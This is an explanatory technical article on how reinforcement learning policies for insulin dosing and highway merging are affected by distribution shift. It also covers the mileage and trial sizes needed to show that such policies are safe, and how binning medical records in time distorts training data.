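# Reinforcement learning policies in healthcare and autonomous driving: distribution shift, robustness and safe deployment

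## Learned policies and the ways the place of use can differ from training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards and penalties for the results of its actions. It produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as giving a dose or turning the steering wheel. Researchers have trained policies to set insulin infusions, replace electrolytes in intensive care and merge cars into motorway traffic. Trial and error on patients and public roads is dangerous, slow and expensive, so researchers mostly train policies on past records or in a simulator and then use them elsewhere. The setting that supplies the training data is called the source domain, and the hospital or city where the policy will act is called the target domain. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations and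 consequences seen in training and those met in use. It can make a policy fail without warning, even if the policy did well in every test in the source domain.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) built GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends an insulin dose every hour during a patient's first day after heart surgery. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that moves a simulated car from an entrance ramp into a busy lane. Both groups describe their task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, which has five components.

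The state describes the situation at one moment. In GLUCOSE, it consists of more than 70 measurements, including vital signs, laboratory values and the last four hours of glucose readings. For the merging policy, it is a list of nearby vehicles, with whether each one is observable, its longitudinal and lateral distance from the car, and its speed relative to the car. The action is what the system does next, either a dose of 0 to 10 units of insulin an hour or one of five manoeuvres (left, right, accelerate, slow down, carry on). The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, are the probabilities of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier affects these probabilities once the state is known, which is a good reason to include past readings in the state.

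The reward is a number that scores each step. GLUCOSE receives +0.2 when glucose is between 140 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). The reward falls gradually to −1 as glucose drops to 70 or rises to 220, and each dose subtracts a further 0.001 times its square to discourage large corrections. Li and colleagues reward safety, a completed merge, and a speed close to the traffic's average. They also total the penalties for collisions and risky moves separately and require the expected total to stay under a limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

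The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Suppose a patient's hourly readings are 200, 190 and 170 mg/dl, with doses of 4, 3 and 1 units. GLUCOSE's formula gives rewards of −0.416, −0.109 and 0.199. With its discount factor of 0.67, the return is −0.416 + 0.67 × (−0.109) + 0.67² × 0.199, or about −0.40. Desman and colleagues chose a factor this low because glucose changes fast. By the usual rule, 1/(1 − $\gamma$), the effective horizon is about three hours, compared with twenty for a factor of 0.95.

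The same dose can lead to good or bad outcomes, so reinforcement learning seeks to maximize the average return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation sets $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equal to the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next step.

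$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right], \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

Many learning methods start with guessed Q-values and adjust them until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree on the available data. The next states $s'$ come from the training data, not the target domain, so the Q-values are at best correct for the environment that produced those data.

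In an invented example, a patient's blood glucose is 200 mg/dl and the policy must choose between 2 and 4 units of insulin. At the source hospital, 4 units brings nine in ten such patients into the target range, a state with a value of 0.3, and causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), with a value of −1.2, in one in ten. The Q-value of 4 units is therefore −0.416 + 0.67 × (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.2) = −0.32. Two units leaves the patient's glucose a little high, a state with a value of −0.1, so its Q-value is −0.404 − 0.067 = −0.47, and 4 units is the better dose. At another hospital, patients are more sensitive to insulin, and 4 units causes hypoglycaemia in three in ten, while the effect of 2 units is unchanged. The Q-value of 4 units falls to −0.52 there, which makes 2 units the better dose, but the policy trained at the source hospital still recommends 4.

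### Three sources of experience

A developer can learn about the dynamics from live trials, from records or from a simulator.

Only a live trial shows how a policy's actions affect real patients or traffic, but the policy also has to make its early mistakes there. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as the reason learning by interaction is impractical where a failure could be catastrophic. A trial's results also come from a particular ward or set of streets over particular weeks, and may not hold elsewhere or later.

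Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of existing records, so training creates no new risk. GLUCOSE learned from the records of 5,228 patients at one medical centre. Such records include the real outcomes of the doses that clinicians chose, but not what a different dose would have done to the same patient at the same hour. The clinicians' way of choosing doses is called the behaviour policy. Tao and colleagues note that no dataset covers every combination of state and action.

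Developers can try any action in a simulator, as often as they like. Li and colleagues ran all their merging experiments in one. In medicine, *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, describes an insulin policy whose developers evaluated it on virtual patients who ate without announcing their meals. But the results follow from the simulator's own equations. If simulated drivers brake for a merging car more readily than real drivers do, a policy can earn high returns in simulation by cutting in.

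### What can differ between training and use

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, the observation that a state produces, the action the installed system carries out, the next state, and the reward. Any of these can differ from training on the day of release or change later, as when a hospital replaces its glucose meters. People who build or approve policies need a slightly different list, because the timing of decisions and the reactions of other people each affect more than one of these parts.

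Starting states differ when a policy is used on other patients or other roads. Desman and colleagues tested GLUCOSE on 649 patients from a database that spans 208 American hospitals. The records listed congestive heart failure for 8% of them, compared with 27% at the original hospital, though some of that gap may come from how hospitals record diagnoses. GLUCOSE's average return, estimated from records in both cases, fell from 0.0 on held-out patients at the original hospital to −0.63. The clinicians' return rose from −1.29 to −1.02, so the policy's lead over them shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. The datasets differed in more than patient mix, so the drop cannot be attributed to starting states alone.

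In driving, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed benchmark results from CARLA, a driving simulator, for seven methods that had learned on motorways and then faced roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. The method that held up best lost about 58% of its return, and the other six lost more than 80%. One of them had gained 8% under mildly changed weather and then lost 96% on the new roads, so its robustness to weather said nothing about layout. (The percentages are approximate, since the baselines come from digitised learning curves.)

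When the dynamics differ from those in training, the same action in the same state has different results. GLUCOSE has no information about food, which matters little on the first day after surgery, when patients eat almost nothing. On the third day, a patient with a reading of 170 needs a different dose if they are about to eat lunch. The same problem applies to the merging policy on a wet road, where slowing down takes longer than it did in training.

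Observations can change while the world stays the same. Many glucose policies read from a continuous sensor under the skin. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes this signal as noisy, and treats insulin in the body, recent meals and exercise as hardly observable. A policy trained on laboratory blood values would therefore receive different numbers from the sensor for the same patient. Similarly, a car's camera may be replaced by one at a slightly different angle. In another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, a policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its return when testers added modest noise to its observations, and 34% when they added noise of the same nominal size to its actions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same nominal noise may not be equally severe for observations and actions.

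A monitor can also miss such changes. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so a check on the images alone would find no change, even though every image is now wrong.

The timing of decisions can also differ between training and use, but it receives less attention. GLUCOSE acts every hour, while *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* uses six-hour steps to match hospital workflow. If a ward ran an hourly insulin policy every six hours, each dose would act for six times as long before the next correction. Retraining on six-hour data with the same discount factor would not solve the problem, because the effective horizon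 would grow from three hours to eighteen. In a car, a slower onboard computer may delay each action. At 30 metres per second, an extra 0.2 seconds between observation and action means the car travels 6 metres further before responding than it did in training.

The goals and rules where a policy is used can also differ from those it was trained on. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes a policy for type 1 diabetes, with an ideal reading of 120 mg/dl and an acceptable range of 80 to 180. GLUCOSE's reward is −0.14 at 120 and highest at 170, a reading the other policy's formula penalises. Each policy could control glucose as intended and still be wrong for the other's patients. The merging policy receives a bonus for matching the average speed of traffic, so it would be rewarded for breaking the law where most drivers exceed a strictly enforced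 speed limit.

People may react to a policy, and their reactions become part of the environment it acts in. *CARGO* (2026), a method that trains several automated cars to merge cooperatively, does not model human-driven vehicles as learning agents, although real drivers do learn. If automated cars always yield, some drivers will probably start to take advantage of them. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) also count the sudden replacement of one member in a team of agents as a distribution shift in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*. On a ward, nurses who have watched a policy recommend low doses may start to round them up, so that patients no longer receive the doses the policy chose.

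### The shift a policy causes itself

A policy's own actions can also lead to situations that are rare in its training data, even when the environment has not changed. Clinicians gave exactly the dose that GLUCOSE would have recommended in 27% of cases at the original hospital and 20% at the others. Many of the remaining differences were presumably small, but a ward that followed the policy would soon have patients with dosing histories that are uncommon in the records. Likewise, a merging policy that accepts tighter gaps than human drivers do will reach positions that rarely appear in human driving logs.

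Wibowo and colleagues class this gap as a consequence of learning, not a shift, because no part of the environment has changed. This helps with diagnosis, since new sensors or fresh data from the target hospital will not fix a gap that the policy itself creates. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, and the gap still counts as a shift under the broader definition used for builders and approvers.

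An error matters more in a control policy than in a one-off prediction because the policy's actions affect the states it meets later. A forecasting program can misjudge a patient's glucose at three o'clock without changing the reading it gets at four, but a policy that gives too much insulin at three has to choose its next dose for a state that its own mistake produced. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes this loop in its basic set-up, in which the agent selects actions and the environment responds with new situations. If the training data cover the new situation poorly, the next action is more likely to be wrong as well, and small errors can grow over time.

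Averages can hide such a decline. Fujimoto and colleagues describe three hypothetical agents whose conditions drift further and further from training. All three have an average return of 10, although one starts as the best and ends as the worst. Ranked by average alone, it would tie with an agent that never declined.

### Rare situations and situations never seen

Each of these mismatches can take a milder or a more serious form, and the form determines how much a method can do about it. A situation may be rarer in training than in use or, more seriously, missing from training altogether. The second case is called a loss of support, because the support of a dataset is the set of states and actions that occur in it with more than zero probability.

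Suppose that hours with readings above 220 mg/dl make up 2% of the training records and 20% of the hours in the target hospital. A developer can correct for the difference by giving each of those hours ten times its normal weight. The resulting estimate is right on average, but it is noisier than the size of the dataset suggests, because only 200 of 10,000 recorded hours have such readings. If the training records contain no such hours, reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

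The data used to train GLUCOSE have both rare and missing cases. Doses above 10 units an hour made up only 2.29% of those given. Desman and colleagues capped all doses at 10, in both the records and the recommendations, and left patients who might need more to a physician. The data contain nothing from the second day after surgery, because the study used only each patient's first 24 hours. Gaps are seldom this easy to identify. With more than 70 measurements in a state, hardly any two patients match exactly, so in practice support means that the data contain similar enough cases, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

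In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used an example with two states, one good and one bad, to prove how hard learning is when a policy can reach states in use that it never visited in training. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. In use, there is a small probability $\rho$ of slipping into the bad state, where one of two actions gives a better chance of getting back. A learner that starts in the good state never visits the bad one during training, so it can only guess which action is better. The paper's full problem asks for the best result over a whole uncertainty set of possible environments.

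If $\rho$ is 0.1 and the better action succeeds 40 percentage points more often, a wrong guess in a three-step episode lowers expected reward by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This loss is small, but a million training episodes would not reduce it, because they contain no more information about the bad state than one episode does. Lu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss both in the world where the first action is better and in the world where the second is. Their theorem concerns a constructed worst case and does not imply that every hospital or road junction has this problem.

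Lu and colleagues point out that the result still holds if training can reach the bad state, but only with a tiny probability at each step, such as $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 30 steps that is about one in a billion. No feasible amount of training would then collect enough examples of the bad state, even though it is formally inside the support.

The difficulty disappears if the learner can try actions from the bad state directly, or if existing data include enough cases of it. A developer of a merging policy can start a simulated car mid-skid and try every manoeuvre from there, as far as the simulator's physics can be trusted. But researchers cannot put a real patient into severe hypoglycaemia to find out which response works best.

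## How much real-world experience a safe policy would need, and what stops it being collected

Most of these gaps would matter little to a developer who could try every action in the target domain often enough. But reinforcement learning uses a great deal of experience. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two small driving policies in a simulator on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, and both still broke traffic rules in tests. A real fleet that learned this way would begin with cars that could not drive. The developer also needs experience to show that the finished policy is safe, and that amount is easier to calculate.

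### Failure-free miles and the rule of three

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of a fatal failure in each mile, independent of other miles. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a fatal failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. A fair test should be long enough that a car no safer than the benchmark has only a 5% chance of completing it without a fatal failure.

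$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The "rule of three" gets its name from rounding 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, up to 3. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied the unrounded figure to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The "95% confidence" means that a car as dangerous as human drivers would pass one such test in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safer.

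A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing the test, with at least one death in 275 million miles. By the same reasoning, a test that allows one death would need about 435 million miles, and one that allows two would need about 580 million.

A developer has to decide what counts as a failure before the test starts, because the definition determines which crashes are counted. In August 2026 a car struck a man in Dallas, and he then hit a driverless taxi in the opposite lane and died, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death would be included in a tally of fatal crashes involving the taxis, but not in a tally of deaths they caused.

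### Estimating a rate, or beating the human one

Passing the zero-failure test only puts a ceiling on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a car's rate $\lambda$ is lower than the human rate $\lambda_0$, Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

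The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers needs to drive 11 billion miles to show that it is safer, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion. The same tests take fewer miles for injuries and crashes because these are much more common than deaths.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
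|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as fixed and known, which makes these figures optimistic. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the zero-failure test would take 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026. That covers only one quarter, but if the rate stayed there, the test would take about 303 million miles.

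The national crash rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, advises against using it because crash rates vary widely from place to place. The two rates being compared must also count crashes the same way. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet that counts every crash its cars are involved in has to be compared with the per-driver rate, or it will look twice as dangerous as it is.

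### What 271 million driverless miles can support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, almost exactly as many as the zero-failure test requires. But Waymo says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in fatalities in the areas where it drives. The zero-failure calculation also assumes that the policy and the domain stay the same, whereas Waymo's miles come from many software releases and five metropolitan areas.

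Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of Waymo's 271 million miles and Atlanta for only 8.6 million. If only local miles counted, a record with no deaths would put the ceiling at 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles in Phoenix, three times the national rate, and at 35 in Atlanta. At an earlier count, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. That was enough to show that it had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but an average human driver would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. That driver would have a 30% chance ($e^{-1.2}$) of having none, so a record with none would have been weak evidence that Waymo was safer. None of the cities gets much snow, so none of these miles show how safely Waymo drives in it.

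Software changes weaken the pooled evidence in a similar way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to building safety arguments, accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and it assesses each new release separately before use. The pooled figure is good evidence about whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but weaker evidence about the next update, which could introduce a new fault. Waymo drives "millions of miles" a week. If that means five million, a single version would have to stay unchanged for more than a year to complete the test.

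Discarding all the miles driven before a change would be too strict, though. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much those miles should count when the same software moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show a failure rate below one in a thousand driving scenarios. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. If the assessor already has 200 summer scenarios, the thousand winter ones raise confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds less and less. The example does not cover a change of software, which is the harder case.

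Some reliability researchers object to the RAND calculation because it ignores everything known about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, points out that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in its safety in advance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to combine road miles with that prior confidence, which can come, for instance, from checks on a car's safety monitors.

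A simplified example shows how much the starting belief matters. Suppose an assessor believes that a car has either half or twice the death rate of human drivers. Starting from even odds, the assessor needs 180 million miles without a death to become 95% sure of the lower rate. Starting from 90%, 46 million are enough. The smaller figure is justified only if there are good reasons for the 90%, and the mailing-list post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove for this reason.

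### The curse of rarity

Even a very long record of driving may contain little that a policy can learn from. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), attribute this to the rarity of dangerous moments in a very complex environment. Training a neural network involves using each batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to improve its results. Most driving data contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash, but they still add noise to that estimate.

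Suppose one moment in a million is dangerous, and every dangerous moment pushes a parameter by +1, which is the correct direction. Ordinary moments push it by +1 or −1 at random and cancel out on average. The true average push is then one millionth, while the noise in an average over $n$ moments is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise shrinks to the size of the true average push only after a trillion moments. If the developer could pick out the dangerous moments and set the rest to zero, a million moments would be enough.

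This is a case of Liu and Feng's theorem, which says that the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least the variance of the filtered one divided by the probability of a dangerous event. If dangerous events become ten times rarer, the variance grows tenfold. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The theorem assumes that ordinary moments affect the estimate as strongly as dangerous ones, which they expect to be roughly true early in training.

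Filtering the data is difficult. Liu and Feng (2022) noted in an earlier version of the paper that crash recordings alone are not enough, because the policy also has to learn from near misses. Much of a crash recording is also uneventful, until somebody does something dangerous. Filtering only removes noise, so the fleet still has to drive through a million moments to encounter one dangerous one, and the wait gets longer as the policy improves. This is one reason developers search for rare crashes in simulation.

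### The size of a clinical trial

Liu and Feng see the same curse in the diagnosis of rare diseases. For treatment policies in intensive care, bad outcomes are often common, and the difficulty is that most patients would live or die whichever dose they received. Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care and a new policy would reduce this to 27%. For a trial with two equal arms, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the standard formula gives the number of patients in each arm:

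$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.27 \times 0.73\,\right]}{(0.30 - 0.27)^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

The trial needs about 7,100 patients in total, more than the 5,228 whose records trained GLUCOSE. If the policy lowered mortality by 1.5 percentage points instead of 3, each arm would need about 14,400.

A hospital that enrolled 500 patients a year would take 14 years to finish the smaller trial, and 28 such hospitals would take about six months. Medical researchers have run trials of this size before, so the obstacle is mostly money and organisation. But the trial would test only the version of the policy that the patients received. If the developer retrained it afterwards, the hospital would have to ask whether the earlier evidence still applied, as a taxi company would after a new software release.

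Small subgroups are a harder problem. If one patient in a thousand has a particular combination of kidney disease, age and medication, a pool of 100,000 patients contains about 100 of them, or 50 per arm. A comparison of that size could reliably detect a fall in mortality from 30% only if the rate dropped to about 9% or lower. Pooling records also puts privacy at risk, because a rare combination of conditions, together with a hospital and a date, may be enough to identify someone. Hospitals can reduce this risk by removing details, but the policy may need those details.

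### Why exploration is worse than a trial

A clinical trial compares a few treatments that investigators specify in advance. Reinforcement learning by trial and error, however, has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse to find out whether it is. A common method is to act at random a fixed fraction of the time. If an insulin policy chose each hourly dose at random with probability 0.1, 92% of patients would receive at least one random dose in their first 24 hours ($1 - 0.9^{24}$). Some of those doses would be 10 units for a patient whose glucose was already close to 70 mg/dL.

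No clinician is uncertain about that dose. Doctors generally consider it ethical to randomise patients only if there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. A study can meet this condition by testing only doses about which informed clinicians disagree, such as 2 or 4 units at a reading of 200. An ethics committee could reasonably approve such a study, but the policy would learn nothing from it about doses that every clinician rejects.

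Consent is also harder to obtain. A trial participant can read a description of both arms, but a learning policy may treat the hundredth patient differently from the first, and nobody can predict how. Many patients in intensive care are too ill to consent, so relatives have to decide for them or special legal rules have to apply.

Delayed outcomes also slow data collection. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, a policy that waits for one group's results before treating the next can learn from about four groups a year. Each result is one outcome for a patient who received perhaps 24 doses, and it does not show which doses mattered. With doses rounded to whole units from 0 to 10, there are $11^{24}$ possible sequences for one day, or about $10^{25}$. Even with three dose levels and four decisions there are 81 sequences, and testing each in an arm of 3,550 patients would take almost 290,000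 people. A learner can manage with far fewer patients by assuming that sequences share information, as the Markov assumption allows, but this saving is unjustified if the state leaves out something important.

A passenger can agree to ride in a car whose driving policy is still learning, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to the risk and cannot opt out. A safety driver makes such tests much more acceptable, but when the driver intervenes, analysts cannot observe what the car would have done next. They have to reconstruct it, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive. They also note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully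 Autonomous Miles* argues that nothing replaces driving without a human in the car. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but interventions by safety drivers do limit what tests can show.

### Have large fleets and pooled records solved the problem?

For injuries, much of this is now out of date. In 2016, Google's whole test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock called driving the necessary distance before release "an impossible proposition". Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven about 200 times as far, so the obstacle was largely the expense. Detecting a 20% reduction in injuries takes no more than 161 million miles, and Waymo reports much larger reductions.

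But Waymo collected those miles by carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the decision to let the first passengers in, and they can only partly inform the same decision for the next city. Demonstrating a small improvement in fatality rates would still take more miles than is practical to collect. At five million miles a week, driving 215 billion miles would take about 800 years, although a 5% reduction in American road deaths would save about 1,800 lives a year.

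The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor cannot tell an unnecessary stop from a missed hazard, and more driving logged the same way would not recover that information. They found that such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tried to use them cautiously.

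Pooled hospital records help most with decisions that clinicians already make in different ways. Pooling can increase the number of examples of a common choice from a few hundred to many thousands, with little risk to anyone beyond loss of privacy. But if no clinician gives 8 units of insulin to a patient with a blood glucose reading of 90 mg/dL, even a million patients' records will contain no example of it, and collecting one would require giving a patient that dose.

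## Turning medical records and driving logs into training data

Even records that cover the right decisions must be prepared before a policy can learn from them, and this can create a new mismatch between training and deployment. A hospital database lists events at irregular times, such as a blood test at 1:00, a new pump rate at 1:10, and then nothing for fifty minutes. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for data with a state, an action and a reward at regular steps. To fit this format, researchers usually cut the timeline into equal windows and summarise each window in one row, which is called binning or temporal resampling. The policy then learns from data that are more regular than the events it will encounter on the ward.

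Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data to regular time intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the real gaps between decisions. Only three of the 50 studies tested their policies prospectively in people. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only historical data.

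Studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually divide patient records into four-hour windows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) summarized the records of 17,898 patients this way. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps, and attributes the practice to one influential study from 2018.

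### What happens inside a four-hour window

A hypothetical patient on an insulin infusion has a mean glucose of 150 mg/dl between 20:00 and midnight. At 1:00 the reading is 240. At 1:10 a nurse raises the infusion from 2 to 5 units an hour, and the readings at 2:00 and 3:00 are 200 and 160. The window from midnight to 4:00 therefore has a mean glucose of 200 and a mean insulin rate of 4.1 units an hour, although nobody set the infusion to that rate. The developer must also decide which glucose value to pair with it.

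| Version of events | Glucose before the decision | Insulin | Glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 240 | raised from 2 to 5 units/hour | 200, then 160 |
| State and action from the same window | 200 | 4.1 units/hour | mean of 4:00 to 8:00 |
| State from the window before | 150 | 4.1 units/hour | 200 |

The same-window convention gives the model information that is not yet available at the bedside when a dose is chosen. Two of the three readings in the average of 200 came after the nurse gave the insulin, so the model learns to choose a dose partly from that dose's effects. If the nurse had given far too much insulin, the row would pair a low average with a high dose, as though clinicians treated low glucose with more insulin.

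*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in sepsis treatment. According to Frost and colleagues' summary of the finding, any measurement taken after treatment starts already reflects the treatment, so pairing the two carries a significant risk of "look-ahead bias". The recommended correction is a shifted alignment, which takes the state from the window before the action. Sun and Tang also define their states and actions this way.

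The shift removes the look-ahead, but in this example it also reverses cause and effect. The reading of 240 that prompted the nurse to act is now counted as part of the outcome. The row shows a patient at 150 who received a lot of insulin and then averaged 200, so insulin appears to raise glucose.

Such reversals are common because clinicians respond quickly. If a response follows a reading by $d$ minutes and windows are $w$ minutes long, the chance that both fall in one window is $1 - d/w$ for $d < w$. Shorter delays raise this chance, so the most urgent responses are the most likely to be reversed. For a ten-minute delay, the chance is 96% with four-hour windows and still 83% with one-hour windows.

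Frost and colleagues counted the reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Staff raised the insulin after a reading above 180 mg/dl in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and cut or stopped it after a reading below 70 in 2,049 cases, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Under the shifted alignment, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose changes fell into a single window and came out reversed, and the share was larger with wider windows. Averaging also hid many dangerous readings (50 and 150 average to a healthy 100) and merged separate dose changes into one.

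### What binning cost in a simulated trial

To measure the effect on patients, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 people with type 1 diabetes. A policy trained in the simulator acted as a competent but imperfect clinician, and each of its doses lasted for a random time between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers prepared its records in four ways: with the original timing, with every ten-minute step counted as a separate decision, and with two-hour and four-hour windows. They then trained one imitation learning method and two offline reinforcement learning methods 50 times on each version, and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients held back from training.

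With the original timing, both reinforcement learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on the original timing. Two-hour windows reduced performance less. The ten-minute version came closest to the original, but only one method beat the clinician with it, and only modestly. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives a policy twelve chances to make an error that leads to further errors.

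The researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, to estimate each policy's return from the records alone. Estimates from the original and ten-minute versions were fairly accurate, but estimates for policies trained on binned data were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns those policies achieved. This overestimation may be the most worrying result in the trial, since a hospital deciding whether to begin a human study would probably have only the estimate.

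All of the binned datasets in the trial used the shifted alignment recommended to correct for look-ahead, so these failures seriously challenge that recommendation. But the trial had no same-window version for comparison, so it does not show that the shift is worse than the convention it replaces. The principle behind the shift still seems right, because a state should contain only what somebody could have known before acting. A four-hour window applies that principle too coarsely, since it also discards everything the nurse learned between midnight and 1:10.

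Some of the loss behind the 60% figure may come from the change of schedule and not from reversed rows, because in the tests the four-hour policies made decisions every ten minutes or at random gaps of up to two hours, never every four hours. Frost and colleagues also point out that their simulator has far fewer measurements than a real ward, which may make binning look more harmful. They add that the gaps between decisions did not depend on the patient's condition. Real nurses check unstable patients sooner. The study also left out model-based methods, which learn to predict the patient's next state.

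### Keeping the original timing

Rows can also be built around decisions instead of fixed time intervals. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) treats every glucose check as a moment when a clinician might ask for advice, which gives 376,310 decisions from 12,209 intensive care patients. It takes the action from a window that starts 5 minutes before the check and ends 30 minutes after it, or 5 minutes before the next check if that comes sooner. In the example above, this would correctly pair the 1:00 reading with the 1:10 change.

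If the insulin rate changes by less than 0.25 units an hour, the row is labeled "maintain". Medical records rarely include decisions to do nothing, so without this label a policy would learn only from the moments when somebody intervened. But if a nurse took 40 minutes to respond to a reading, the rule would wrongly label the delay as a decision to leave the dose alone.

Rows at irregular intervals need a semi-Markov decision process, a model in which the time until the next decision can vary. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argued for using it in medicine. The model discounts rewards by elapsed time instead of the number of steps. With Frost and Harris's discount factor of 0.999 per minute, a reward keeps 97% of its value after 30 minutes and 79% after four hours.

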